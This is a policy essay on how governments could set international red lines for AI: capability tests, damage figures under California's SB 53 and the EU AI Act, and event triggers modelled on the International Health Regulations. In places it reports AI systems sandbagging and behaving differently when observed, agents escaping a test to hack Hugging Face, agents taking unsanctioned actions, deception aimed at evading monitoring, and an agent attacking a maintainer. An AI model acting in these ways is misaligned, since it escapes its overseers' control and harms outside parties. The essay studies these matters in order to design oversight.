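AI companies have written the most developed capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to define levels of risk they would treat as intolerable, and several have since published safety frameworks that do so. In a typical framework, the company names a harm, such as a crippling attack on a power grid, and describes the AI ability that would make it likely. The company then chooses tests as proxies for that ability, decides what result would count as having it, and specifies the safeguards that result would require.

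Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "critical" level for cyberattack if, roughly, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI cannot test this by having a model attack real power stations, so it needs substitutes, such as exercises on mock networks. If a model reaches the level, the company commits to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Global Call quotes this commitment as a red line already in operation.

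Anyone with access to the test could check the score, but the company judges whether that score means the model could bring down a grid. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best methods for making such judgements. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate a probability for each, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. Companies also define their risk levels differently. The Global Call notes that in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological risk of its newest models as medium while OpenAI rated its own as high, and it argues for harmonising the definitions.

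### Would a rival accept the result?

Autonomous replication looks like the easier capability to test. Testers can put a model in a sealed network with some money and an account for renting servers, then see whether it sets up a working copy of itself. The result is nearly a yes or no, but it depends on the set-up as well as the model. A model that can reach its own weights may only need to copy a file, while the same model may fail if security is good. A rival could reasonably object to either set-up. The rival could also suspect that a model failed on purpose, since some advanced systems already behave differently under observation, according to the London experts.

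Testing for dangerous capabilities can cause the kind of incident it is meant to prevent. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Britain's AI Security Institute that AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people in nineteen events across ten test runs.

"Uplift" means how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. An uplift study compares people working alone with people using the system, and sometimes with the system working alone. Suppose that 10% of novices working alone complete a harmless task that stands in for a step in making a weapon, and 25% do so with the system's help. With 20 people in each group, two succeed alone and five succeed with help. If the system made no difference and the same seven people would have succeeded either way, random assignment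 would put at least five of them in the assisted group about one time in five. Researchers would need about 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual standard of statistical significance.

A larger trial would settle the numbers, but governments could still disagree about what they mean. One could call the result an increase of 150%, and another could point out that three-quarters of the novices still failed. They could also disagree about which tools the comparison group, working "alone", may use. If those include last year's freely available models, each new model adds little, and a series of small increases might never cross the threshold even as the total danger grows. The evidence is also hard to share, because a developer that shows a rival exactly how its model helped with a weapon may give the rival the same help.

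The United States and China do not yet share a vocabulary for such arguments. Experts in the Brookings dialogue decided they needed parallel American and Chinese glossaries to be sure what the other side meant, and Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* contains the American one. A rival government is therefore unlikely to accept a company's announcement that its model has passed a test. It might accept the result if both governments had fixed the tasks, conditions and pass mark beforehand and it trusted whoever ran the test. Such a test seems achievable for replication but would be much harder for uplift.

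### What the three desirable properties rule out

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight other specialists propose three properties of a good red line. It should be clear, with the behaviour well defined and measurable. It should be obviously unacceptable, meaning that violations do severe harm and clearly offend social norms. It should be universal, applying in the same way across places, times and contexts.

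They list nine candidates and concede that some are too unclear to serve as bright lines. Advice on weapons of mass destruction is hard to define because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. Defamation law has grey areas and differs between countries. Discrimination has a similar problem because countries protect different groups.

A strict reading of the three properties rules out more thresholds. A ban on physical attacks by AI is not universal if it exempts authorised military systems, and the specialists allow that it might. A ban on breaking into computers is fairly clear, but many break-ins do little damage, and intelligence agencies would want an exemption. Self-replication fits the properties best, although one unapproved copy that an engineer deletes within the hour may harm nobody. Almost everyone finds help with weapons of mass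 destruction unacceptable, but it is not a clear line. The three properties therefore favour lines that observers can check over lines around the worst outcomes. That may be acceptable if a threshold only has to start a conversation between governments.

### Why national laws mostly forbid uses

Countries have had more success at forbidding uses. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that influence AI regulation but host no frontier developer. As of 30 July 2026, these jurisdictions' prohibitions addressed how people use a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, "so enforcement waits on harm". Only 22% of the provisions they found were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies had power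 to act on their findings.

A regulator can stop an illegal surveillance system before it has misidentified anyone, so "waits on harm" overstates the point a little. But these governments do have to wait until somebody uses the model. Most have little alternative, because a foreign company fixes the model's abilities during training, and they can regulate only the businesses and people who use it at home. The sample excludes the United States and China, the two countries best placed to enforce a capability threshold. The study's results therefore suggest that an agreement among middle powers could easily borrow from national bans on uses but would have to write most of its capability thresholds from scratch.

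### A line for inspection and a line for response

Governments could respond to these difficulties by having a capability threshold trigger only an inspection and reserving restrictions and sanctions for incidents. Inspections, like notifications, could rest on weaker evidence than sanctions, though a needless inspection would take up some engineers' time and expose some trade secrets. The body that the 21 countries proposed would work roughly this way, since crossing a capability threshold would trigger a meeting of states. Participants in the London workshop discussed a stronger version, in which certain capability milestones would automatically trigger tighter restrictions.

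This division of labour makes sense and answers most of the complaints about measurement, but it has drawbacks. Leading developers tend to reach similar abilities within months of one another, so inspections would soon become routine, and the threshold would work more like a licensing system than an alarm. Inspectors would also need access to models that the US and Chinese governments regard as strategic assets, and neither government signed the September statement. Inspection alone would also not prevent the irreversible harms that are the reason for drawing the line early. If inspectors found that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, no agreement between governments would oblige anyone to withdraw it.

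## Thresholds set at damage done

A threshold set at damage done avoids the argument over test results. Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down hospital networks in three countries and 60 patients die. Health ministries can count the dead without seeing the model or the developer's records, and the developer's government cannot plausibly deny the deaths. Governments don't need to agree on how the model works or what it might have done next.

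Several laws on AI incidents already set their thresholds largely by damage. They bind companies, not states, but they are the closest thing to a draft of an international damage threshold.

### California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law of September 2025, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses, in "a single incident". The statute is archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Falls in share prices don't count. The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

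These numbers govern only part of the duty to report. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, which brings in the figures of 50 people and $1 billion
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
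- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

A single injury therefore makes weight theft or loss of control reportable, and only deception is reportable without proven harm. Some papers describe the rule on weights differently because the statute defines "critical safety incident" twice. The whistleblower definition, in the Labor Code, also covers weight theft that causes property damage, but the reporting definition, in the Business and Professions Code, does not.

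A developer must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Officials may pass reports to the federal government, but the statute does not provide for sharing them with foreign governments.

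In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not cover the break-in because the law required injury. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

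### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU sets a much lower bar and mostly describes it in words. Article 3(49) of the AI Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
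- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The draft guidance is meant to make these words measurable. For example, damage to property should exceed 5% of the purchase price to count, among other conditions. For a machine that cost €20,000, this floor is €1,000, about a millionth of California's figure. Disruption of infrastructure must be "irreversible", so a week-long national blackout that left the grid undamaged would apparently not count as such a disruption, though it would count if the AI malfunction behind it led to a death.

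The European Commission's *Article 73* lists the deadlines. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the deadlines for a separate Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced general-purpose models may sign.

| Event | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | No separate rule |
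| Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight theft | No separate rule | 5 days | 15 days, for weight theft that leads to death or injury |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of rights | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days, if it meets one of the four definitions |

Article 73 also sets a two-day deadline for reporting an infringement that is widespread across member states. National authorities must immediately notify the Commission of any serious incident, so the Act already has a form of cross-border notification within the EU.

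Article 73 has little practical effect as of December 2026. It covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in July postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 73 is in the ninth chapter, so its starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which probably leaves Article 73 with almost nothing to apply to.

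The duty on general-purpose models is in force. Developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay if their models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The Office gained the power to enforce this duty on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and lawyers were disputing how far the Act applies, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

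The Code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to comply with the Act. The Code asks developers to file an initial report even when they only suspect, with reasonable likelihood, that their model was involved. It also asks them to update that report at least every four weeks and send a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company could argue that a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a serious incident, even though the Code's five-day rule for security breaches seems not to require proven harm. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions precedence, and none of the four results listed in Article 3(49) is a security breach.

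In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

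### Adding up smaller incidents

European banks and insurers follow more finely graded rules under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which deals with failures of and attacks on their computer systems. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets thresholds on several scales, including these:

- clients: more than 10% of those using the service, or more than 100,000
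- duration: more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in a system that supports a critical function
- countries: an impact in at least two EU member states
- cost: more than €100,000 to the firm

Other thresholds cover transactions, lost data and reputation. A firm must report an incident that affects critical services and either crosses any two of the thresholds or involves a malicious break-in that could lead to data losses. Suppose a bank's payment system fails for three hours, affecting 4% of its clients at a cost of €60,000, with no lost data and no publicity. If all the clients are in one country, the failure crosses only the duration threshold and the bank need not report it, but the bank must report it if clients in a second country also lose service, which crosses a second threshold.

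DORA also requires a firm to treat recurring incidents as a single major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the test for a major incident. According to the regulation, repeated small failures may reveal a serious weakness in how a firm manages risk.

The AI laws have no equivalent. The Code lets a developer put several similar incidents in one report, but this only saves paperwork. Suppose thieves exploit the same flaw in a widely used AI agent ten times, and each theft costs $150 million. Under a $1 billion line for a single incident, no theft counts, although together they cost $1.5 billion. If governments add up the losses, the total reaches $1.05 billion with the seventh theft, in time to prevent the last three. A lawyer might argue that all ten are a "single incident" under SB 53, which doesn't define the phrase, but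 a threshold between rival states should not depend on that argument.

Adding up losses also creates problems. If the thefts come five weeks apart, no six-month period contains more than six of them, or $900 million, so a window as short as DORA's would miss the series. A longer window would include it, but also more unrelated incidents. Ten victims in ten countries may also not know that they share a flaw, whereas a bank can see all its own failures. And governments would have to agree on what counts as the same cause. If "the agent obeyed instructions hidden in a web page" is one root cause, it could link thousands of incidents involving different products, and their total would cross almost any threshold.

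### When the count comes too late

Some harms keep growing while officials count them. Suppose a model helps someone make a disease that kills 2% of the people who catch it, about 20 days after infection, and that infections double every four days. When the death toll reaches 50, about 2,500 people must have been infected 20 days earlier. Infections have since doubled five times, to 80,000, and about 1,600 of those people will die unless doctors find a treatment. These numbers are invented, but any fast-spreading disease with a delay before death would behave similarly. Doctors would probably raise the alarm well before the fiftieth death, but in that case the warning would not have come from the damage threshold.

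Reporting deadlines add to the delay, especially because of when they start. The Article 73 deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of the incident, and the Code's runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which might be months after the attack. Early estimates of severity can also be too low. Japan raised its rating of the Fukushima accident on the nuclear event scale from 5 to 7 about a month after the accident began.

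### Deaths are visible, but causes may not be

Damage thresholds only partly avoid the need for agreement about how AI works. Outsiders can count deaths, but an AI threshold also requires that AI contributed to them, and judging that takes experts.

SB 53 requires that the model "materially contribute" to the harm, and it excludes risks from information available in much the same form from sources other than AI models. The test in the Commission's draft guidance is whether the harm would have happened, in its actual form, without the AI incident or malfunction. The guidance also counts indirect causes, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment.

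Both tests become difficult when a person uses AI to do deliberate harm. Suppose poisoners kill 70 people after a chatbot corrected an error in their recipe. The victims' government says the poison would have failed without the correction. The developer's government replies that the poisoners would have found the answer in a textbook within a week. Although the number 50 is a bright line, "materially contribute" is a standard, and applying it means judging how much the model helped. Capability thresholds are hard to apply because they require the same judgement.

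### Choosing a number and a unit

Any figure for deaths or losses is somewhat arbitrary, and the same figure is more serious for a small country than a large one. A loss of $1 billion is trivial to the American economy but a tenth of annual output for a $10 billion economy. DORA addresses a similar problem by combining a percentage with an absolute figure, so that a failure counts if it is large for the firm or large in absolute terms. An AI agreement could do the same, perhaps with a threshold of "$1 billion or 1% of national output".

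Financial losses are also easier to dispute than deaths. DORA counts lost revenue and staff costs, while SB 53 counts only damage to or loss of property, so the losses from the same shutdown could be $200 million under one method and $2 billion under another. Governments would have to choose a method before an incident, since afterwards each would know which method favoured it.

Psychological injury does not yet have an agreed unit. SB 53 refers to bodily injury in its rules on weight theft and loss of control. The Code covers serious harm to mental health, and the draft guidance counts a psychological disease as serious if it impairs day-to-day functioning. A doctor may be able to apply this definition to one patient, but it is much harder to apply to a chatbot's users. OpenAI reported in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Stress-testing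 AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts this at around 500,000 people. Many of them would presumably have had such problems anyway, so the figure is not a count of people harmed by ChatGPT. The harm also has no definite start date. An international damage threshold should probably leave out this kind of harm until researchers can measure how much of it AI causes.

### Keeping damage for the gravest responses

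Defenders of damage thresholds can accept that these thresholds give poor warning and still argue for using them to trigger sanctions. Sanctions are meant to penalise whoever was responsible and discourage the next offender, rather than stop an incident in progress, so they can wait until the damage has been counted. Proven deaths also provide some of the certainty that sanctions require by establishing that the event was grave, though they don't establish who was to blame.

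This reply is persuasive for sanctions but weaker for restrictions on a model or the chips that run it, because those restrictions are meant to prevent further harm. A government that waits for 50 deaths before asking another to suspend a model has lost most of the benefit of suspending it. Even for sanctions, the number is most useful before an incident, because governments then know what they risk by letting their companies or agencies act carelessly.

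A hostile government can also use a damage threshold to judge how much harm it can do without triggering a response. A state that expects sanctions at $1 billion in losses may treat $900 million as safe and keep each operation just below the threshold. Counting related incidents together would close part of this gap, as would a clause allowing consultation or a joint investigation after smaller losses.

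## Thresholds set at listed events, before harm is proved

A clause allowing consultation after smaller losses would still make governments wait for a loss. Supporters of event triggers want governments to respond to a few listed events, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights, on the day they happen, even if nobody has been harmed.

Gomez and colleagues argue that setting a threshold before harm is proved is justified when three conditions all hold: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, a law that makes the developer wait for confirmed harm may delay the developer until someone else traces the outbreak to the model.

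The argument depends on the harm being likely. Suppose misuse of stolen weights would cause a loss of 100 units. A joint response means a loss of 1 unit whenever it comes, but it prevents the harm half the time if it comes at once and only one time in twenty if it comes after the first victims. If one theft in five would lead to misuse, the expected loss is 11 units from responding at once and about 19 from waiting. If only one theft in a hundred would, the figures are 1.5 and about 1, so waiting is better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the list has to be short and leave out events that are alarming but rarely lead to harm.

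### Notifiable diseases as a model

The International Health Regulations already contain such a list. They bind 196 states, according to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). A state must report even one case of any of the four listed diseases, such as smallpox or wild-type polio, even if the patient recovers and infects nobody. The list works as a bright line because WHO publishes case definitions for all four diseases alongside its *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. A laboratory can usually determine whether a patient has one of them.

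For other events, officials ask the four questions, including whether the event is serious and whether it is likely to spread abroad. They must report the event if at least two answers are yes. They must always ask these questions about certain diseases, including cholera, yellow fever and Ebola. The Norwegian Government's *IHR Brief 2* explains that officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent event, whatever its origin. If it qualifies, they have another 24 hours to notify WHO. If it doesn't, they reassess it when they learn more, according to the flowchart in the Bahrain Ministry of Health's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*.

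Once WHO receives a report, its Director-General decides whether to declare an emergency, after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially need a coordinated response. After a declaration, the Director-General can recommend measures such as screening travellers, but governments don't have to follow the advice. The Regulations therefore use a bright line to trigger some reports, but declaring an emergency requires judgment under a broader standard.

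The standard led to a slow emergency declaration for Ebola in 2014. The disease had spread unrecognised in Guinea for about three months when the government reported it in March. The Director-General declared an emergency on 8 August, more than four months after that report, when countries had counted over 900 deaths. The Director-General had declared an emergency over polio, a listed disease, in May, after fewer than 100 cases that year, although health workers had also been trying to eradicate polio for decades.

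Covid-19 was new in 2020, so it was not on any list. On 1 January WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It received information on 3 January, although the Regulations require governments to send a first reply within 24 hours. The expert committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, and the Director-General declared an emergency on 30 January, when there were nearly 8,000 confirmed cases. Many governments still did little until March. An AI agreement could have the same problem if a listed event led to a prompt warning but every later step needed a fresh judgement.

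Amendments in force since 19 September 2025 deal mostly with those later steps. MIA's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported that the amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General can declare when a disease threatens to spread across borders and strain health systems, among other conditions. According to PINA, each state must also designate a national authority for the Regulations. The list still has four entries. The UK Government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, which reflects the amendments, does not limit the polio entry to the wild type.

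### Eight questions about an AI incident

Gomez and colleagues combine a short list of immediate triggers with a longer assessment for everything else. Assessors work through eight criteria in order and end with one of three outcomes: escalate, alert or discard.

1. **Cause.** Was AI a causal factor? If it clearly was not, discard the incident. If the evidence is weak, keep the case open and look for more.
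2. **Scope.** Does the system belong to an excluded field, such as military use?
3. **Immediate triggers.** Has one of three listed events occurred? If so, escalate at once.
4. **Pattern.** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them as a group.
5. **Severity.** Has harm in any recognised category reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
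6. **Spread.** Has harm occurred in at least two jurisdictions? If so, escalate. Also escalate if harm is still spreading across borders and is irreversible or needs action abroad to contain it. If it is spreading across borders but neither is true, issue an alert.
7. **Irreversibility.** Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. **Near miss.** Did the world narrowly avoid harm of level 4 or 5, from a fault that other developers or countries may share? If so, issue an alert. Otherwise, discard the incident.

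The immediate triggers are expert-level help with making or releasing a CBRN weapon, the theft of the weights of a model that would greatly assist misuse, and a developer's loss of the confirmed ability to correct or shut down a system. The theft is not a trigger if somebody has confirmed containment.

The pattern test's time limit between related incidents depends on what the incidents have in common. It is about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model, and 60 days for a similar use or group of users. It is 90 days when different companies' models behave in the same harmful way, because such patterns take longer to notice.

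Intent was one of the framework's 27 candidate criteria, but the researchers dropped it. Officials seldom know at the start whether an incident was an attack or an accident, and the health regulations require a report either way. An advantage of event triggers is that governments can start containing a stolen model before they know who stole it, provided that the response is meant to help and not to punish.

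### What happened in the ten tests

The researchers tried the framework on ten documented incidents and on variants in which they changed some of the facts.

| Incident | Outcome | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored espionage using Anthropic's Claude Code | Escalate | Severe harm in several countries |
| Sexual deepfakes made with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Cross-border harm, after grouping |
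| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Psychological harm to chatbot users | Escalate | Cross-border and irreversible harm, after grouping |
| AI agent's public attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that other agents could repeat |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli military targeting systems | Discard | Military exclusion |
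| OpenAI's alleged failure to warn police before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI not a cause of the shooting |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Severe harm, after grouping |
| Russia-linked effort to plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severe harm, after grouping |

None of the ten incidents escalated through an immediate trigger. The CBRN trigger applied only in a variant of the ricin case in which AI involvement was confirmed. The test is therefore weak evidence about the part of the framework closest to a bright line. The researchers also chose the incidents and made the judgements themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different results. They recommend further exercises with governments and developers.

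The ricin result does not quite fit the framework's own rules. Indian police had arrested a qualified doctor who already knew some toxicology, and no public evidence showed that AI had helped. The researchers discarded the case at the first question, then wondered whether the framework needed a "hold for investigation" status. But under criterion 1, assessors already keep a case open when the evidence about AI's role is weak. Investigators or OpenAI would have any record of the suspect's chats, so the right answer was probably "not yet known". It is dangerous to drop a suspected weapons case because nobody has shared the evidence.

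The military case is a bigger problem. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* describes criterion 2 as having no excluded fields, so that governments can see every severe incident, but also as a check for excluded fields such as military use. The test discards the Israeli systems under a military exclusion, although Gomez and Machado thought this was potentially the most severe of the ten incidents. They suggest referring such cases elsewhere. The choice matters a great deal for an agreement between rival powers. The American and Chinese proposals in the Brookings dialogue were all about military AI, but governments are least likely to open military systems to one another. An exclusion would make the agreement easier to sign but would leave out some of the incidents most likely to start a war.

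### Harms that appear only in groups

The deepfakes show why the framework groups incidents. In January 2026 thousands of users, acting independently, used Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, too low to escalate. Together, the images led regulators in twelve jurisdictions to open investigations, which satisfied the cross-border test. The psychological harm to chatbot users was similar, since no single conversation looked like an international incident.

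Grouping worked less well for severity. The grouped deepfakes score 3 in one part of the paper and 4 or 5 in another. The scores for psychological harm are inconsistent too. The researchers attribute the difficulty to a scale built around tangible damage, with no good measure of distress or loss of dignity. The scale also does not account for victims' ages, although nearly 10% of the content that the organisation AI Forensics recovered showed minors.

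Both cases depended on the cross-border test, which is far too easy to meet. Read literally, it requires assessors to escalate any harm that AI has caused in two countries, however slight. A shopping agent that wasted €50 of one customer's money in France and €50 of another's in Germany would qualify. The test needs a minimum level of severity, or assessors will constantly have to escalate minor incidents.

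The time limits can also separate incidents that form a real pattern, because the framework has no means of reopening a closed window. French intelligence analysts, journalists and auditors linked parts of the Russian influence campaign months or years after the events, largely from evidence that no AI developer had.

### Watching for abnormal changes

Gomez and colleagues compared their framework with SB 53 and the EU's rules and found three faults in current law: most triggers require confirmed harm, incidents count only individually, and some definitions use legal terms that nobody can test quickly. Their companion paper on the stress test adds that the laws assume an incident has a beginning and an end, which doesn't suit harm that continues at a low rate.

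The last fault also affects the researchers' own framework. Psychological harm from a chatbot used worldwide would meet the cross-border test every day, so governments would either be permanently on alert or tend to ignore the test. Polio is a similar case, since the emergency declared in 2014 was still in force more than a decade later.

The researchers propose to monitor such harms against a tolerance, an agreed range within which no escalation is needed. Financial firms treat fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating when losses go outside the usual range. For AI, developers and governments would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then decide how large a rise, over how long, calls for a report. A long-running harm would then produce a distinct event, such as a sudden jump after a model update, that one government could report to another.

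Today's figures are not yet suitable for setting such thresholds because companies are measuring different problems in different units. OpenAI has estimated the share of its weekly users who show signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment", such as distorting a user's view of reality, and found severe potential for it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild potential in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70.

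A tolerance also needs a fixed point of comparison. Suppose developers must report any month in which a harm is more than 10% above the previous month's level. A harm that grows by 3% a month will never trigger a report, but after a year it will be about 43% higher. Comparing each month with a fixed baseline year as well would reveal the rise. Developers would also have to keep their method of measurement the same, or recalculate old figures when they change it, because a better detector can find more cases even if the harm hasn't grown.

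### What would make the three triggers bright

The AI triggers do not yet have anything like WHO's case definition for smallpox. The table gives one possible wording for each.

| Trigger | Words that need judgement | A more testable wording | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN assistance | "expert-level assistance" | A model gave a user information on a list that specialists had agreed beforehand | Dangerous help that is not on the list |
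| Weight theft | "significant uplift", "containment" | A complete copy of a listed model's weights is on a computer that its developer did not authorise | Partial copies and imitations |
| Loss of control | "confirmed ability to intervene" | An authorised person ordered a system to stop, and it was still running an hour later | Harmful behaviour by a system that nobody has tried to stop |

CBRN assistance would be the hardest trigger to define. A list of the kinds of help that count would have to be secret because it would show which steps are most useful in making a weapon, and rival governments might not want to show each other what they fear most. Even with a list, specialists could disagree over whether a vague answer contained a listed item. A developer's decision to report a user to the police over suspected weapons work is easier to observe, but developers might make fewer reports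 if each one caused an international alarm. The CBRN trigger will probably remain partly a standard that requires case-by-case judgment.

Weight theft is much closer to a bright line. Governments could settle the question of "uplift" in advance by listing the models covered, such as every model that its developer rates as high-risk. They could also drop the condition about containment, because a thief can copy a file in minutes and recovering one copy doesn't prove that there are no others. The health regulations' timetable would fit reasonably well, giving the developer's government 48 hours to check a suspected theft and then 24 hours to notify others.

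There is no agreed test for loss of control, and Gomez and colleagues word their trigger differently in the main text and an appendix. In the main text, it applies whenever the developer lacks confirmed ability to intervene in a system or shut it down. A company that publishes a model's weights can never shut down other people's copies, so any incident involving that model would qualify. The appendix avoids this problem by also requiring that the system has evaded its developer's control, but it doesn't define "evaded".

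The researchers decided that the agent that attacked the software maintainer had not escaped control because its developer could still intervene, although nobody had identified the operator or the underlying model. A stop order with a time limit would show more clearly whether an agent is under control. This test should count orders from whoever is running the system as well as from its developer. Network faults would cause some false alarms, which would be tolerable if the first response were only a phone call.

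Governments would have to revise these definitions as AI changed, so it would help to keep the technical details outside the main agreement, as WHO does with its case definitions. Changing the list itself would be slower. Amendments to the health regulations bind every state that does not reject them by a deadline, as South Centre (2025) explains, whereas the separate Pandemic Agreement needs ratification. Even so, the latest amendments took more than 15 months to enter into force after adoption. According to Burci's *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)* (2026), the United States started the amendment process and then rejected the result. If one of two AI powers rejected a change to the list, the two would be working from different lists.

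## The view that no fixed threshold should be set

Two governments can also avoid disputes over a list of incidents by agreeing only to talk, leaving officials to decide case by case which events warrant a call and which warrant more. The United States and China have roughly this arrangement now. It is easier to negotiate than a threshold, but its defenders also have stronger arguments for it.

### The case against a published line

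A published damage threshold tends to permit everything below it, since a hostile state can keep each operation just under it. If a government publishes nothing, an attacker has to worry about a response at every level of damage. The United States has long taken this approach to Taiwan, declining to say exactly what it would do if China attacked.

Suppose a hostile state gains a dollar for every dollar of damage it does, up to $1.8 billion, and would lose $3 billion if the victim responded. If the victim has published a threshold of $900 million and the attacker takes it seriously, the attacker does just under $900 million of damage. If the victim has published nothing, the attacker may think the victim's private threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and $1.8 billion. Each extra dollar of damage then adds about $1.67 to the expected penalty but only a dollar to the gain,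 so the attacker does best not to attack.

This result depends on how likely the attacker thinks the victim is to respond. If it sees only a 50% chance that the victim would respond to anything, the expected penalty under ambiguity falls to about 83 cents per dollar of damage, and the attacker causes the full $1.8 billion in damage. A published line would still keep the damage below $900 million, because crossing it would gain the attacker at most another $900 million at an expected cost of $1.5 billion. With these figures, ambiguity works better when the attacker puts the chance of a response above 60%, and a published line works better between 30% and 60%.

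Ambiguity also deters only deliberate acts. A company that loses control of a model is not choosing how far to go, so uncertainty about the threshold can't deter it. Deterrence is therefore a decent reason to leave sanctions undefined, but hardly justifies doing the same for a warning system.

A fixed threshold can also commit governments to act in a case nobody anticipated. Suppose two governments agree to suspend trade in AI chips after any theft of a listed model's weights, and an engineer then copies a two-year-old listed model onto a laptop to impress a future employer. The governments must either impose a penalty neither wants or let the theft pass, which would make their next threat less believable.

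Thresholds for AI also become outdated quickly. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals on benchmark scores by about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% by October. A capability threshold drafted in January based on the leading models would have applied mainly to American companies. By autumn it would have applied to companies in both countries, giving China a new reason to seek to renegotiate it.

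Some governments object less to a threshold than to the international bodies it might lead to. Once states agree on what counts as an incident, somebody will propose a body to verify incidents, and later one to decide the consequences. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote in September 2026 that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over AI (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

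Kratsios has some reason to expect pressure in that direction. A month later the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But two governments can define which incidents warrant a phone call without creating an international body, so this objection does not apply to a purely bilateral definition.

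### What AI researchers think of red lines

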